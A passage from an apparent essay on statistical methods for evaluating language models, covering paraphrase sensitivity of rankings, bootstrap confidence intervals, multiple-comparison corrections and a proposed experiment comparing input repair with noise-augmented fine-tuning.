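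On one task, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 with one paraphrase of the instruction and ninth with another. That example exaggerates the problem, because Mizrahi and colleagues picked the two paraphrases whose rankings agreed least. Their broader measure, Kendall's W, is more convincing. It is 1 when the models rank in the same order under every paraphrase and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the 15 harder tasks from BBH.

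A bootstrap is a convenient way to account for dependence between test items. It repeatedly draws new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) draws whole questions rather than single paraphrases, because paraphrases of the same question aren't independent. When instructions also vary, researchers should draw whole instructions too. Methods that involve training also need several training runs.

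The same paper cites Messing's finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its true size, a nominal 95% confidence interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time.

Testing many methods raises the risk of a false positive. If no real differences exist, ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. Sadrieh therefore requires each comparison to pass at 0.5%. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for such tests.

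A lead that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two methods are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a difference. Anyone who wants to claim that repair matches training should choose a margin in advance, such as one point, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. *A Calibrated Instrument* includes such tests. It also compares a model with a second sample from itself, where the true difference is zero. If that comparison shows a clear difference, something is wrong with the procedure.

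### An experiment on repair and training

The dispute between repair and training needs a test in which both start from the same model and the same practice on the task. Four systems would be enough for the main result:

- the model fine-tuned on clean messages, with no repair
- the model fine-tuned on clean messages, with single-pass repair of each new message
- the model fine-tuned on a mixture of clean and noisy messages, with no repair
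- the model fine-tuned on the mixture, with single-pass repair

The task could be to sort customer messages into 20 categories. Fine-tuning would use the same messages, labels and number of steps for every system, so that only the noise differs in training. Each system would get 20 tuning trials and three training runs. The training noise would be synthetic typos and word substitutions. The test would use 6,000 real messages, some typed and some transcribed by a speech recogniser, with no repairs or deletions beforehand.

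Sixty people would each write one instruction for the task, and each instruction would be paired with 100 of the messages. All four systems would receive the same pairs. If two systems disagreed on 6.5% of the messages, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points. Accounting for shared instructions and repeated training would probably raise it somewhat.

The main comparison is between the clean-tuned model with repair and the noise-tuned model without it. The researchers would announce a margin of one point before starting. If the confidence interval for the difference lay entirely beyond that margin, one approach would have won on this task. If it lay entirely inside the margin, the choice would depend on cost, and an operator with few messages would choose repair. If it crossed the margin, the researchers would need a larger test.

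Testing the noise-tuned model with repair would show whether noise tuning and repair fix the same mistakes. If repair raised the clean-tuned model's score by 3 points and the noise-tuned model's by almost nothing, noise tuning would have made repair unnecessary. If repair raised both scores by 3 points, an operator who has the resources for it should combine it with noise tuning.

Researchers could then add two more systems to the comparison. Putting a spell checker in front of the clean-tuned model would show how much of the benefit requires a language model. Adding CoIPO's loss to the noise-tuned model's training would show whether a special objective improves on training with noisy examples alone. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with a much larger model, because a strong model may gain less from both approaches.
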